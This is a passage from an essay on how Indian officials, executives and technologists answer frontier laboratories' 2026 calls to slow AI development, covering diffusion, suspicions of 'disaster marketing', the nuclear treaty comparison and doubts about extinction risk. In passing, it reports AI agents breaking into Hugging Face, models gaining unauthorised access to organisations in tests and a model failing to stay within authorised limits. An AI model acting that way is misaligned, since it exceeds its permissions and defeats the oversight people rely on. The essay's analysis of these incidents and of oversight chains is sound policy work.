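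Nilekani developed the argument at the Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, in a conversation with Dario Amodei moderated by Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal (Voice&Data, *AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He praised the speed at which AI models were improving, but called diffusion "a different ballgame" involving institutions, policy, negotiation and trust. He thought India had learned how to do it with Aadhaar and with UPI, a payments network that handles about 20 billion transactions a month, and therefore wanted the country to become the "use case capital of the world".

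In the fullest account, from Business Today (2026), Nilekani proposed starting with the user, asking how to help a billion people get better education and health care and half a billion farmers earn more, and only then choosing the technology. When Amodei repeated his idea that AI might bring India growth of 20 to 25 per cent a year, Nilekani said he would be happy with 10 per cent, Shinde reported in *Diffusion of technology a different ballgame*.

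Nilekani warned that people would turn against AI if all they saw of it was deepfakes and higher electricity bills. "The resentment of the blue-collar worker led to the train wreck of globalisation," he said, and white-collar resentment would do the same to AI.

Nilekani could be right to fear that people would wreck AI, and the signatories of the extinction statement could also be right to fear that AI would destroy people. In the reports of the conversation, he did not call a loss of control impossible or even unlikely, so his warning is poor evidence against one. He also spoke of a "race to the bottom" that was faster than the race to the top. Shinde took this to mean technology spreading without adequate safeguards or shared benefits, which would bring Nilekani closer to the people who worry about safety.

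Amodei did raise safety in the same session, saying that AI systems must be predictable and remain under human control (Mint, 2026). Shinde and The New Indian Express left this out and focused on diffusion, the subject of the session.

Nilekani has a commercial interest in AI diffusion, since Infosys sells services that help companies adopt AI and had become Anthropic's partner. This does not make him wrong, and he had been saying much the same for at least ten months before the partnership. According to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026), he told a Bloomberg forum in Delhi in October 2026 that nobody can bottle this technology, and dismissed predictions of doom for companies like Infosys as "disaster marketing".

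### Officials, analysts and columnists

After the heads of the AI laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, several other Indians answered them with the development argument. Sources in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told the Press Trust of India on 21 September that there was "no reason" to pause Indian research, because India was not at the frontier.

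On 1 October the Singaporean broadcaster CNA published *Neither feasible nor desirable*, an analysis from Bengaluru whose title quotes Ravi Venkatesan, founder of an Indian research body, the Institute for Human Flourishing. He said that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". If India held back, he argued, foreign companies would still sell AI to Indian customers, and Indian firms and workers would miss the gains. He expected small and informal businesses to lose most.

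Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India told CNA that the countries and companies building the most powerful models had largely shaped the debate about slowing down. She thought the more relevant question for India and much of the Global South was how to use AI in agriculture, education and public services.

Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, gave a different reason for haste, based more on competition than on poverty. Foreign clients already expect Indian IT companies to work faster and charge less, and if the companies cannot, the work may go to competitors, to software platforms or back to the clients. The industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year. Ghosh also told CNA that companies were running AI projects with smaller teams and hiring fewer graduates, so the spread of AI that keeps contracts in India could also produce the resentment Nilekani fears.

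In *AI ambition needs guardrails*, a column in Financial Express, the chairperson of the GTT Foundation wrote that India's immediate priority was "less about the existential risks" than about using AI for growth, listing health care, education, agriculture, small businesses and financial services. The chairperson added that safety mattered as much in India as anywhere else, and that Indian software companies might make money from it by testing other people's AI.

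The longest statement of the case is an undated Founding Fuel essay, *India Is Asking the Wrong Question About AI*. It argues that high-productivity countries will use AI to cut costs, while a country short of expertise can use it to multiply what its workers can do. "India does not suffer from excessive automation," it says. "It suffers from too little." AI could group similar cases among the tens of millions pending in India's courts, find precedents and draft routine orders. It could also let one doctor supervise many more patients. The essay argues that India should aim to lead in operating AI and leave the competition to build it to others.

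Cost is one argument for this preference. In Deccan Herald, two academics discussing the government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 wrote that training one frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use as much electricity as a town. They contrasted this with AI platforms that had already improved prices and logistics for nearly 1.8 million farmers in twelve states. But not every Indian company accepts the division of labour. Founding Fuel's writer cites the start-up Sarvam AI as having given up building frontier models, but in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (Business Standard, September 2026), Kumari reported that Sarvam planned a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

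### Slower adoption or slower laboratories

Venkatesan rejected slower adoption, but the laboratory chiefs had not proposed it. Amodei had asked companies to improve their most capable models more slowly. A clinic in Bihar could keep installing last year's software while Anthropic and OpenAI slowed that work.

In Delhi, Amodei had said that AI's economic impact could grow much larger even if the technology stopped improving, because companies take so long to adopt it. If he is right, India could spend years catching up with existing models and would lose fairly little from slower progress in California. The development argument is therefore a good reason for India not to slow its own adoption, but a weak reason to oppose a slowdown by the frontier laboratories. Kumari reached a similar conclusion, suggesting that India could use a slowdown to expand its computing capacity, develop models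 for local needs and strengthen security.

A slowdown would still have disadvantages for India. Amodei told the summit that Anthropic's latest model worked better in ten Indian languages, so people who speak them benefit from new models. Founding Fuel's writer, too, wants Indian companies to adapt the most powerful models into smaller and cheaper systems. Mithun MK, a columnist for the Delhi daily The Pioneer who supports a pause, warned that it must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to keep their lead.

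### Unlikely, distant or beyond India's influence

People who call extinction a rich country's concern may mean that it is unlikely, that it is distant, or that India cannot affect it. They rarely say which, and different evidence would settle each claim.

Few of these Indian writers argue that the danger is unlikely. The columnist of NDTV's *The AI Revolution* called the extreme scenarios "deeply contested", but thought their possibility justified serious safeguards and international discussion. Founding Fuel's writer comes closest to arguing that the danger is unlikely, claiming that AI systems "do not possess agency" because they cannot sign contracts, be sued or bear responsibility. That is legally true, but systems that cannot be sued can still do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

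Nobody can measure how often AI causes extinction, but people could measure steps that might lead there, such as whether more capable systems break their limits more often and whether engineers notice and correct them in time. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one run in 47,000, a low rate that could still produce many cases as companies make more runs. A single figure also doesn't show a trend. If the rate fell over several generations of increasingly capable models, under tests designed to provoke trouble, the danger would look much less likely.

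The slow spread of technology makes the claim that the danger is distant somewhat more plausible, but it would not delay an accident in a laboratory. Nilekani's 10 to 15 years is an estimate of how long adoption takes, which affects when the benefits and job losses arrive. Amodei gave a much shorter timetable for the models themselves, and the two agreed that adoption would lag behind. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, before any customer was involved.

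Judging how distant the danger is requires knowing how quickly AI systems are taking over the research that produces their successors. The Financial Express columnist noted that companies already use AI to conduct research as well as to assist researchers. If people remained essential to that work for many years, a longer timetable would be reasonable, but it would not justify waiting if safeguards take just as long to agree on.

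The ministry was right that pausing Indian research would do almost nothing to reduce the danger, but India may still have influence over foreign laboratories. *The door is open* (Hindustan Times, 2026) identified "three critical levers" that Indian legislation could use to shape AI safety. India is also one of ChatGPT's largest markets, which OpenAI would not want to lose. Mithun MK pointed to the summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, which had just met in New Delhi. He thought India could have argued there that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption from AI. The leaders' declaration recognised AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

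There are reasons to doubt that India would succeed. In Delhi, the White House had rejected global governance of AI, and its June order to Anthropic had cut off Indian users' access to two models. Sridhar Vembu of Zoho, whose 2023 petition was more hopeful about international limits, now considered a worldwide pause unlikely. According to Kumari, he wanted India to invest in basic research and stay out of the US-China rivalry.

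India could test its influence without committing much, either by accepting Amodei's offer to work together on testing models or by requiring foreign companies to share safety results before selling to the Indian government. If a laboratory changed how it tested or released a model in response, that would show India has some influence. If the companies refused or withdrew, the ministry's position would be much stronger.

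### Would a catastrophe spare India?

The simplest reply to the development argument is that a country can suffer from a dangerous system it did not build. The Mumbai lawyer Prashant Mali said in The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* that India may not yet make frontier models, "but India can certainly become the victim of one." Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, similarly says in its subheading that India cannot be "a bystander to superintelligence".

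This reply is strongest for disasters that cross borders. If somebody used AI to design a new pathogen, a crowded country with too few doctors might well suffer more than a rich one. The shortage of doctors that makes AI attractive to Indian hospitals would also make such an attack deadlier. The reply will not persuade people who think the danger is negligible, because it depends on the danger being real.

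Wide adoption also increases India's exposure to failures short of extinction. Nilekani told the summit that he wanted to "make agents work for people" in their own languages and dialects. Agents that can pay bills or claim benefits need access to the systems that hold people's money and records, and India has put more than a billion people on such shared systems. A fault or an attack could therefore spread widely. Patralekha Chatterjee, who wrote the Free Press Journal column, argued that AI safety "is not a luxury imported" from countries that build frontier models, because failures matter more as systems become more autonomous.

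However, Chatterjee's argument about exposure does not apply to extinction, because a system capable of killing everyone could kill Indians whether or not India used it. The argument is a reason to worry about fraud, cyberattacks and breakdowns in public services, which can be severe without threatening humanity.

Founding Fuel's writer suggests that companies address these ordinary failures by building systems that pass a case to a human when they are uncertain, and thinks 95 per cent accuracy with supervision can be worth more than 98 per cent without. This would probably prevent many mistakes if the system recognised its own uncertainty, but it would do little about an agent that was confidently working around its limits. The writer also looks forward to AI letting one doctor oversee far more patients, and that success would leave less human supervision for each patient.

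### Can India worry about both?

Several Indians who want faster adoption also want precautions. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the advisory firm AI&Beyond, told CNA that India should not slow general use of AI, but should slow deployment where mistakes, secrecy or concentrated power could permanently harm people, as in hiring, credit, welfare, health care and surveillance of workers. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, wanted to accelerate AI development while building Indian defences against misuse, and described AI as a "weapon system". Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, an article for the news site Newslaundry, allowed that the laboratory chiefs might be self-serving but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

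Some precautions serve both purposes. If companies have to report incidents quickly, officials learn about bank frauds as well as AI agents that have escaped their test environments. Ministry sources told reporters in September that they were tightening the rules on when and how organisations report AI-related cyber incidents. Other measures are narrower, such as a limit on training very large models, which would not help farmers. The development argument has some force when it comes to testing such models, because the engineers able to do it could often build better tools for clinics, and India would have to take them away from other work.

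So far there is little sign that fear of extinction has drawn resources away from development. The Deccan Herald article reports that the government cut its planned spending on the national AI programme for 2025–26 from 2,000 crore rupees to 800 crore, which the two academics attribute to difficulties in implementation. Mali said that India's AI Safety Institute was still being set up in July 2026 and had no power to license models or order shutdowns. Showing that concern about catastrophe crowds out development would require an example of a health, farming or school programme that lost staff or money to it, and the executives and analysts who spoke to CNA did not name one.

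### What surveys show

Survey evidence is better for comparing general worry about AI than for comparing fear of extinction. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a 25-country study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It put the question to a nationally representative sample of Indian adults in face-to-face interviews between January and April 2025, and to Americans in June.

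| Country | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | No answer (remainder, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) compared the 19 per cent of Indians who were mainly concerned about AI with half of Americans. But about a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Among those who did, about 26 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 51 per cent of Americans, so the gap is smaller but still large. Indians were also slightly more likely to be mainly concerned than mainly excited, which does not fit the common picture of India as enthusiastic about AI.

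Many Indians had no opinion because they knew little about the subject. Fewer than half had heard even a little about AI, and only 14 per cent had heard or read a lot, compared with 47 per cent of Americans. Trust may also play a part, since 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans.

Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had generally heard more about AI. Concern was less closely tied to wealth. Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, and South Koreans, who are much richer than Indians, were the least concerned of all. The study is therefore weak evidence that worrying about AI is particular to rich countries.

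The polling company Ipsos found much more enthusiasm for AI in India. In its 2026 survey, 79 per cent of Indian respondents said that AI made them excited and 63 per cent that it made them nervous. Respondents could say both, whereas Pew made them choose one or say they felt both equally, so the 63 per cent and Pew's 19 per cent do not contradict each other. The samples also differ greatly. The Ipsos (2026) report on India describes "online consumers" and affluent Indians, of whom more than 80 per cent said they understood what AI is. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI, so the Ipsos sample probably exaggerates India's enthusiasm.

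An earlier Ipsos survey, from 2023, has the same bias but gives some support to Nilekani's fear of a backlash. MediaNews4U's *51 pc Indians fear AI replacing current job* (2023) reported that almost six in ten urban Indians were nervous about products and services that use AI. The headline omitted the word "urban". Urban Indians are more likely to hold office jobs, so their fear of replacement is what one would expect if white-collar resentment were building.

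None of these figures measures fear of extinction, and the surveys from 2023 and 2025 came before the AI incidents of July 2026. To learn whether Indians regard extinction as a foreign worry, pollsters would have to ask them about it directly, in villages as well as cities, and ask Americans the same question.

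## Are the warnings a competitive ploy?

Sridhar Vembu of Zoho doesn't believe that the heads of the frontier laboratories mean what they say, though someone could call extinction a rich country's concern and still believe them. In an interview on 23 September 2026, published in Business Standard's *AI doom fears overstated, global pause unrealistic*, he said the companies want everyone else to slow down "so they can move faster and monopolise the market".

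Indians voice this suspicion in several versions and often mix them, though evidence against one may not count against the others. Some think frightening claims advertise the product, because a machine that might end humanity sounds powerful and therefore worth investing in. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them to keep smaller rivals out. Foreign policy writers worry more about countries than companies, and fear that a worldwide slowdown would preserve the American lead and keep India dependent on foreign models.

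### "Disaster marketing"

Nandan Nilekani has dismissed warnings about AI and jobs, not extinction, as marketing. At the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in Delhi on 13 October 2026, he was asked about a remark by Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, who had called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" for workers. According to Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026), he replied that this was "all disaster marketing to suit the interests of large capital", and he called the fear that AI would wipe out jobs in Indian IT services "hogwash".

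*India will be leader in AI diffusion at scale* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports his remarks more loosely. It has him saying that people should not look at AI through a "disaster marketing" lens, which a reader could easily take as an answer to Dario Amodei.

In these reports Nilekani does not explain whose capital benefits, or how. He may have meant that forecasts of mass unemployment lead investors to pay more for AI companies, because they expect the companies to sell products that do the work of millions of employees. It would be reasonable to suspect a company's forecast for that reason, but Georgieva runs a public institution that sells no AI.

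He has said less about catastrophe. At an event in Bengaluru in May 2024, he claimed that the chatter about "AI doomerism" had quietened, according to NDTV Profit's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*. He added that companies should handle AI responsibly and regulate themselves, with something like the oath doctors take. In October 2026 he named agents that "go rogue" among his worries, and counted preventing this as part of the work AI projects would bring. So he accepts a small version of the danger, and his own company stands to earn money from guarding against it.

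### Warnings before a share sale

In an explainer on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Mint asked whether the laboratory chiefs' warnings were sincere or advertising. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly aiming for stock market listings at valuations of a trillion dollars. The Czech business site Newstream, in *AI elita šlape na brzdu. Trhy znervózněly* (2026), cited a CNBC report that Anthropic might list on the Nasdaq at up to $2 trillion.

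Rohit Saxena and a fellow researcher at the Foundation for Advancing Science and Technology make the same point in *Kicking down the AI ladder*, published in The New Indian Express. They think Amodei wants to be today's Oppenheimer. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, had a change of heart after it was built, whereas Amodei is warning the public while his company prepares to sell it shares.

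The timing is suspicious, but these listings could explain only the most recent warnings. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement more than three years before the listings were in prospect. Researchers were discussing the danger at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When DailyO asked in 2023 whether the extinction statement was hype, the suspicious coincidence was that Nvidia had reached a trillion-dollar valuation that day. AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before a large deal.

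AI share prices fell when the warnings were loudest, though they should have risen if fear sold the shares. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reported that Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, lost 8 per cent on 14 September. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for the industry's infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain. Altman had just ruled out a listing in 2026 on safety grounds, so for that year at least he gave up the event that the warnings were supposed to promote.

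This is weaker evidence in Anthropic's case, because the company had no public share price to fall. It was still seeking a valuation of nearly $2 trillion in November, so the essay does not seem to have damaged its plans. Amodei may also have had a selfish reason to be candid, because American investors can sue a company that hides serious risks when it sells shares.

### Rules and rivals

Vembu mainly argues that a company that sincerely wants to slow down can do so without asking anyone else. "Nobody is putting a gun to their head," he told NDTV the same day, according to NDTV Profit's *'Can Slow Down Themselves'*. He compared the companies to good students who tell their classmates not to study for an exam while studying in secret. He also pointed out that they had launched new models within days of asking for a slowdown. Reuters had reported Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 the day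 before.

The argument works if AI resembles the thin ice in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, where holding back alone is sensible. It works much less well if AI resembles overfishing, because Amodei could then sincerely believe that his company's restraint would achieve little unless competitors joined in. Many people similarly ask for a law that applies to everyone before they will give something up themselves.

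The joke about students also leaves out that Amodei had not asked anyone to halt training, as Kumari (2026) noted in *AI slow down*, so launching a model the next week was consistent with his essay. The launch also shows that the essay required Anthropic to give up little right away.

Mint's writers found "substance" in the claim that regulation could raise barriers for younger start-ups, and cited Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, who wondered whether large companies were trying to stifle competition. The barriers would arise because testing a model, admitting outside evaluators and writing reports cost roughly the same whether a company is rich or poor. If this work cost $14 million, to take an illustrative figure, it would use 5 per cent of everything the Indian developer Sarvam AI has raised and 0.01 per cent of what Anthropic has raised.

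Mint could find no real precedent for an industry asking to be regulated. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998, when the software industry had already matured, and nuclear power was a rare case in which governments controlled a technology from the outset. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* also remarked that industries rarely seek their own regulation, which might suggest that the chiefs are unusually worried. But the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and then shape it for their own benefit. The chiefs could therefore be asking for rules out of either worry or self-interest.

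Altman told his Delhi audience in 2023 that OpenAI wanted regulation only for itself and anyone bigger, and Amodei's plan would send evaluators into frontier laboratories. Sarvam's largest existing model, at 105 billion parameters, is among the Indian systems that CNA describes as far smaller than the leading ones. A rule that applied above a high threshold of computing power would exempt such companies for now, but it might cover them later, because computing gets cheaper and Sarvam is planning a model nearly ten times as large. Indian start-ups should therefore care whether the threshold would rise over time, regardless of Amodei's sincerity.

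So far the companies have not obtained rules that shut anyone out. At the end of September, six of them signed an accord at the White House, promising internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and start-ups face no penalty for not signing it. A cynic could reply that the companies gained a reputation for responsibility without any law to obey, but that does not give them a monopoly.

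Vembu doubts that the plan he attributes to the companies would work. He thinks there are too many competing models, and that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge customers, is falling too fast to justify trillion-dollar valuations. Nilekani made a similar argument in Delhi when asked about American and Chinese control of AI. He compared it to electricity and printing, which no single company supplies to the whole world, and expected "a huge number of players". If they are right, frightening people about AI would not give any company a lasting monopoly. Companies could still try, and falling prices would give them a stronger reason to. But a technology that no company can monopolize is also hard for anyone to slow down, which ought to worry people who think the danger might be real.

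### The nuclear comparison

The American order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's foreign users until 1 July, showed India how much it depended on foreign models. In The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides*, a writer from the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, concluded that access had become a privilege the United States could grant or revoke at will. The writer expected this to push India towards cheap Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and that this would create a different dependence.

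Saxena and his co-author compare the proposed limits on AI with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and requires every other member to do without them. India never signed it. The two researchers write that the treaty limited the spread of weapons but entrenched the privileges of the countries that already had them, and that those countries have not kept their promise. India rejected what the politician Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid", went decades without foreign nuclear technology and built its own capability. In 2008 it obtained a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control nuclear exports. The researchers argue that the people calling loudest for restraint in AI built their own systems without it and will go on benefiting.

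Their best evidence is Amodei's call for bodies "authorised and inspected by the government" to test frontier models. The government would be the American one, so Washington could influence which models people use in Delhi. Amodei objected that the process behind the June order was not transparent or grounded in technical facts. Saxena and his co-author reply that he had called for this power and should not be surprised that the government used it at the first chance. This is a good argument against his proposal, whatever his motives. But the order is poor evidence of a trick by Anthropic, since the company lost access to its foreign customers.

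A former Indian ambassador to China also fears that the nuclear pattern will repeat itself. His Indian Express article, *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, warns that when leading powers agree to reduce risks between themselves, the agreement can become the basis for discriminatory controls on everyone else. He reports that Chinese state media read Amodei's essay in a similar way. Global Times called it a "Cold War script" in which America first widens its lead by restricting China and then negotiates a slowdown from a position of strength. Beijing has an interest in that interpretation because Chinese companies are catching up and American export controls hurt them.

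Still, the accusation has some merit. Kumari reports that Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead over China because falling behind would carry its own risks. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, published in July, says more bluntly that Washington speaks of safety while seeking to preserve its lead. It cites an estimate by the United Nations' scientific panel that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. A freeze on building such machines would preserve those shares.

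A slowdown by itself would not freeze the current ranking. If only the leading laboratories slowed down, everyone behind them would gain on them, which Amodei worries about in the case of China. The ranking would freeze only if the same limits applied to the followers, or if the leaders also restricted sales of chips and models. India trains nothing near the frontier, so a limit on the most capable systems would still leave it a great deal of room to grow. It has more to fear from export controls, which the United States can impose without slowing down, as it did in June.

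The American government is also unlikely to support a plan to lock in America's lead by slowing AI development. President Trump has called the case for a slowdown a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. Mint's explainer suggested that the warnings might serve American interests, then reported that Trump had rejected them. Amodei may hope to slow down while preserving the lead, but the government thinks following his advice would lose it.

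The comparison with nuclear weapons also has technical limits. Hindustan Times points out that inspectors can count nuclear material and watch missile silos, whereas people can copy AI models, hide them or use them through the cloud. Large data centres are easier to find than copied software, so a rule about computing power might still work. Some countries would probably evade a treaty that tried to stop them using models they already had.

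Not everyone in India draws the same lesson from the nuclear past. *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, an Indian Express column on the Delhi summit, recalls that the physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a 1955 United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy and pressed for poorer countries to share in the technology. Western governments helped India build its first facilities. By the mid-1970s India was isolated, which the columnist blames partly on Indian misjudgement of nuclear politics. China and South Korea entered the field much later and now dominate reactor exports to the Global South. On this reading, India was hurt by its own choices as well as by unfair rules, and refusing to join an AI agreement could hurt it again.

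To avoid a permanent hierarchy, Mithun MK proposes that India agree to restraint only alongside wider access to AI, computing power for public purposes and systems in local languages, with a fixed date for reviewing the agreement. In Business Standard, Ajay Kumar also treats superintelligence and its concentration in two countries as dangers that governments have to address together.

### Warnings that cost something

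Many people who have warned of extinction have no AI product to sell. The professors who signed the extinction statement, including Hema Murthy of IIT Madras and Shrisha Rao in Bangalore, would gain nothing obvious from a rule that shut out Anthropic's competitors. Alarm can bring academics and non-profit groups grants and attention, but these rewards are small next to a trillion-dollar listing, and a professor could also get attention by calling the fear absurd.

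Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is stronger evidence that the warnings are sincere, because it apparently cost him his unvested shares. Their value is not public, but it may have been large because the company was approaching a listing. He also accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", an accusation that seems unlikely to be marketing. A departing employee is well placed to reveal that a company's warnings are a marketing plan, but Coxon said his colleagues earnestly believed them. However, one resignation is a small sample.

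The companies have also held back some of their own work, which partly answers Vembu's demand that they slow down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

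Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the pauses cost, but a company with enormous bills for computing power does not leave a finished model unsold for the publicity. OpenAI did have reasons besides extinction to be careful. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and a similar attack by a product on general sale could have led to lawsuits and new laws. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's managers feared what their systems might do, but weak evidence that they feared extinction in particular.

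It is hard to believe that the whole alarm is an advertisement when some of the people raising it have lost money by doing so. But a frightened executive could easily also prefer rules that suit his own company, and these facts are little evidence against that. Samrat X and Sharma allowed for both motives on Newslaundry.

### What a motive can show

Suppose that the sceptics are right and every laboratory chief is warning for money. Their warnings would then tell us very little, but the danger could still be real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Write $D$ for "the danger is real" and $W$ for "the executives warn about it". Then

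$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The left side is the odds that the danger is real, given that the executives warned about it. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the warning. The second is how likely the executives were to warn if the danger was real, divided by how likely they were to warn if it was not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If the executives would have issued the warning in either case, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. So if the warning proves to be a ploy, this reader should be neither more nor less worried than before it was issued.

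A warning from someone who gains nothing by it counts for more. To take an invented example, if such a person is three times as likely to speak up when the danger is real, their warning raises a one-in-ten chance of danger to one in four. Real warnings influence one another, so a hundred signatures from people who read the same papers are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. Coxon's lost shares show that he meant what he wrote, but sincere people can be wrong, and the evidence for a loss of control has to come from how AI systems behave.

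An executive's warning could in principle be evidence against the danger, if companies tended to raise the alarm only about harmless products. Tobacco companies denied a danger they knew about. A sceptic might say that a company with a truly dangerous product would hide the danger, as they did, so a public warning suggests that the company thinks its product is safe. But a company that was bluffing would have little reason to let independent evaluators examine its systems, as Amodei and Altman have promised to do. If the evaluators get full access and publish what they find, outsiders will not have to rely on anyone's sincerity.

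The nuclear comparison supports the same conclusion, although the Indians who use it rarely say so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that wrote it, but nuclear weapons could still destroy cities. India objected to the treaty's terms and never claimed that the bombs were safe. Indians can likewise object to who writes the AI rules and who carries out inspections without settling whether AI is dangerous. The former ambassador accordingly advises India to welcome any American-Chinese step that reduces risk, to insist that many countries negotiate the standards, and to ask for a place in the arrangements for reporting incidents. He also wants India to be able to test frontier systems independently, which would let Indian engineers check the laboratories' claims.

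India has already passed up one chance to sign an international call for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. Twenty countries and the European Union made the call after the United Nations Security Council heard Amodei and Altman in September. The signatories included Germany, South Africa, Australia and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China signed, so neither had imposed the text on other countries.

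## Do Indian technologists find the danger technically credible?

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, accepts that AI can do serious harm but does not see how it would kill everyone. He told the news site Rediff on 24 September 2026 that "a long set of decisions" stands between an AI system and any effect in the real world (Warrier, 2026, *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*). Other Indian technologists have called the danger implausible for different reasons, some of which contradict each other.

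### A long set of decisions

A chatbot only produces text. Before that text can injure anybody, people have to connect the system to equipment or accounts, allow it to act, and leave it running when something looks wrong. Ravindran denied that there is "a clean path from AI development to human extermination", and said that AI is not sentient and that people could switch a dangerous system off. In his view, the July attack on Hugging Face also depended on human decisions, because people had turned off the safety controls on OpenAI's agents.

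Some invented numbers show how much protection a chain of decisions can give. Suppose a harmful action has to get past five people, each of whom would stop nine such actions out of ten. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that one engineer gives an AI agent standing permission to act, so that the other four never see what it does. The chance rises to one in ten. The number of decisions therefore matters less than whether separate people still make them.

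In *Building bigger AI models sans safety systems worrying*, an interview with the Chennai daily DT Next, Ravindran said that one AI agent can now set a task for another and perhaps interact with the outside world. He thought this could have unintended consequences "that we may not be able to control". He answered "In many ways, yes" when asked whether engineers were building the engine first and the brakes later.

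The two interviews are compatible, because he discussed extinction in one and accidents in the other. He told DT Next that even one death from an AI system's unintended action would be too many. But his worry about accidents weakens his reassurance about extinction. In the second part of the Rediff interview, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), he says his biggest fear is that people will rush to deploy AI before it is ready. People in a rush are likely to skip the decisions he expects will keep everyone safe.

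Ravindran also complained that people who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent do not explain how it would happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had given a higher figure in September. Ravindran is right that nobody can check such a number without knowing the reasoning behind it. A novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him, but applying this to AI assumes that the machine is playing against us, which is a large part of what Ravindran disputes.

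Despite his doubts, Ravindran does not support the race to superintelligence. He asked what economic value superintelligence would have, and suggested that investors could agree to fund only AI that directly benefits people. He argued that humanity had held back before, since nobody is pushing the limits of human cloning. Sridhar Vembu and his fellow petitioners used the same example in 2023. But cloning was easier to give up, because no company was earning billions from it.

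Ravindran is one of 40 experts on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, but he told Warrier he was speaking for himself. He said the panel's task was to report what the evidence shows and "not make any hypothesis". This rule is sensible for describing present harms but of little use for judging extinction, which nobody can observe in advance. Any view of that danger, including that it is negligible, depends on a hypothesis about what more capable systems will do.

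### Already here, or never coming?

Satyen K. Bordoloi (2023) made a much bolder argument in *Why AGI, superintelligence fears for AI are unfounded*, published on the Indian technology site Sify six weeks after the extinction statement. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He then cited ChatGPT passing almost every professional exam people had given it, from law to medicine, other programs writing novels and screenplays, and AI beating people at the board game Go years before. Bordoloi concluded that we already live with superintelligence, and asked why doomsday had not come.

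The argument fails at the second step. Passing a medical exam puts a system on par with a competent graduate, far short of greatly exceeding human beings. Bordoloi also combined the achievements of separate programs, though a program that plays Go cannot draft a contract. Like the critics DailyO had cited, he was judging the systems of 2023, whereas the signatories of the extinction statement mainly feared later ones.

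His better point is that a machine can do very well in tests without being dangerous. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions, so its knowledge of medicine gave it no power over a hospital. Like Ravindran's similar objection, this point has become weaker because companies now give AI systems tools and accounts.

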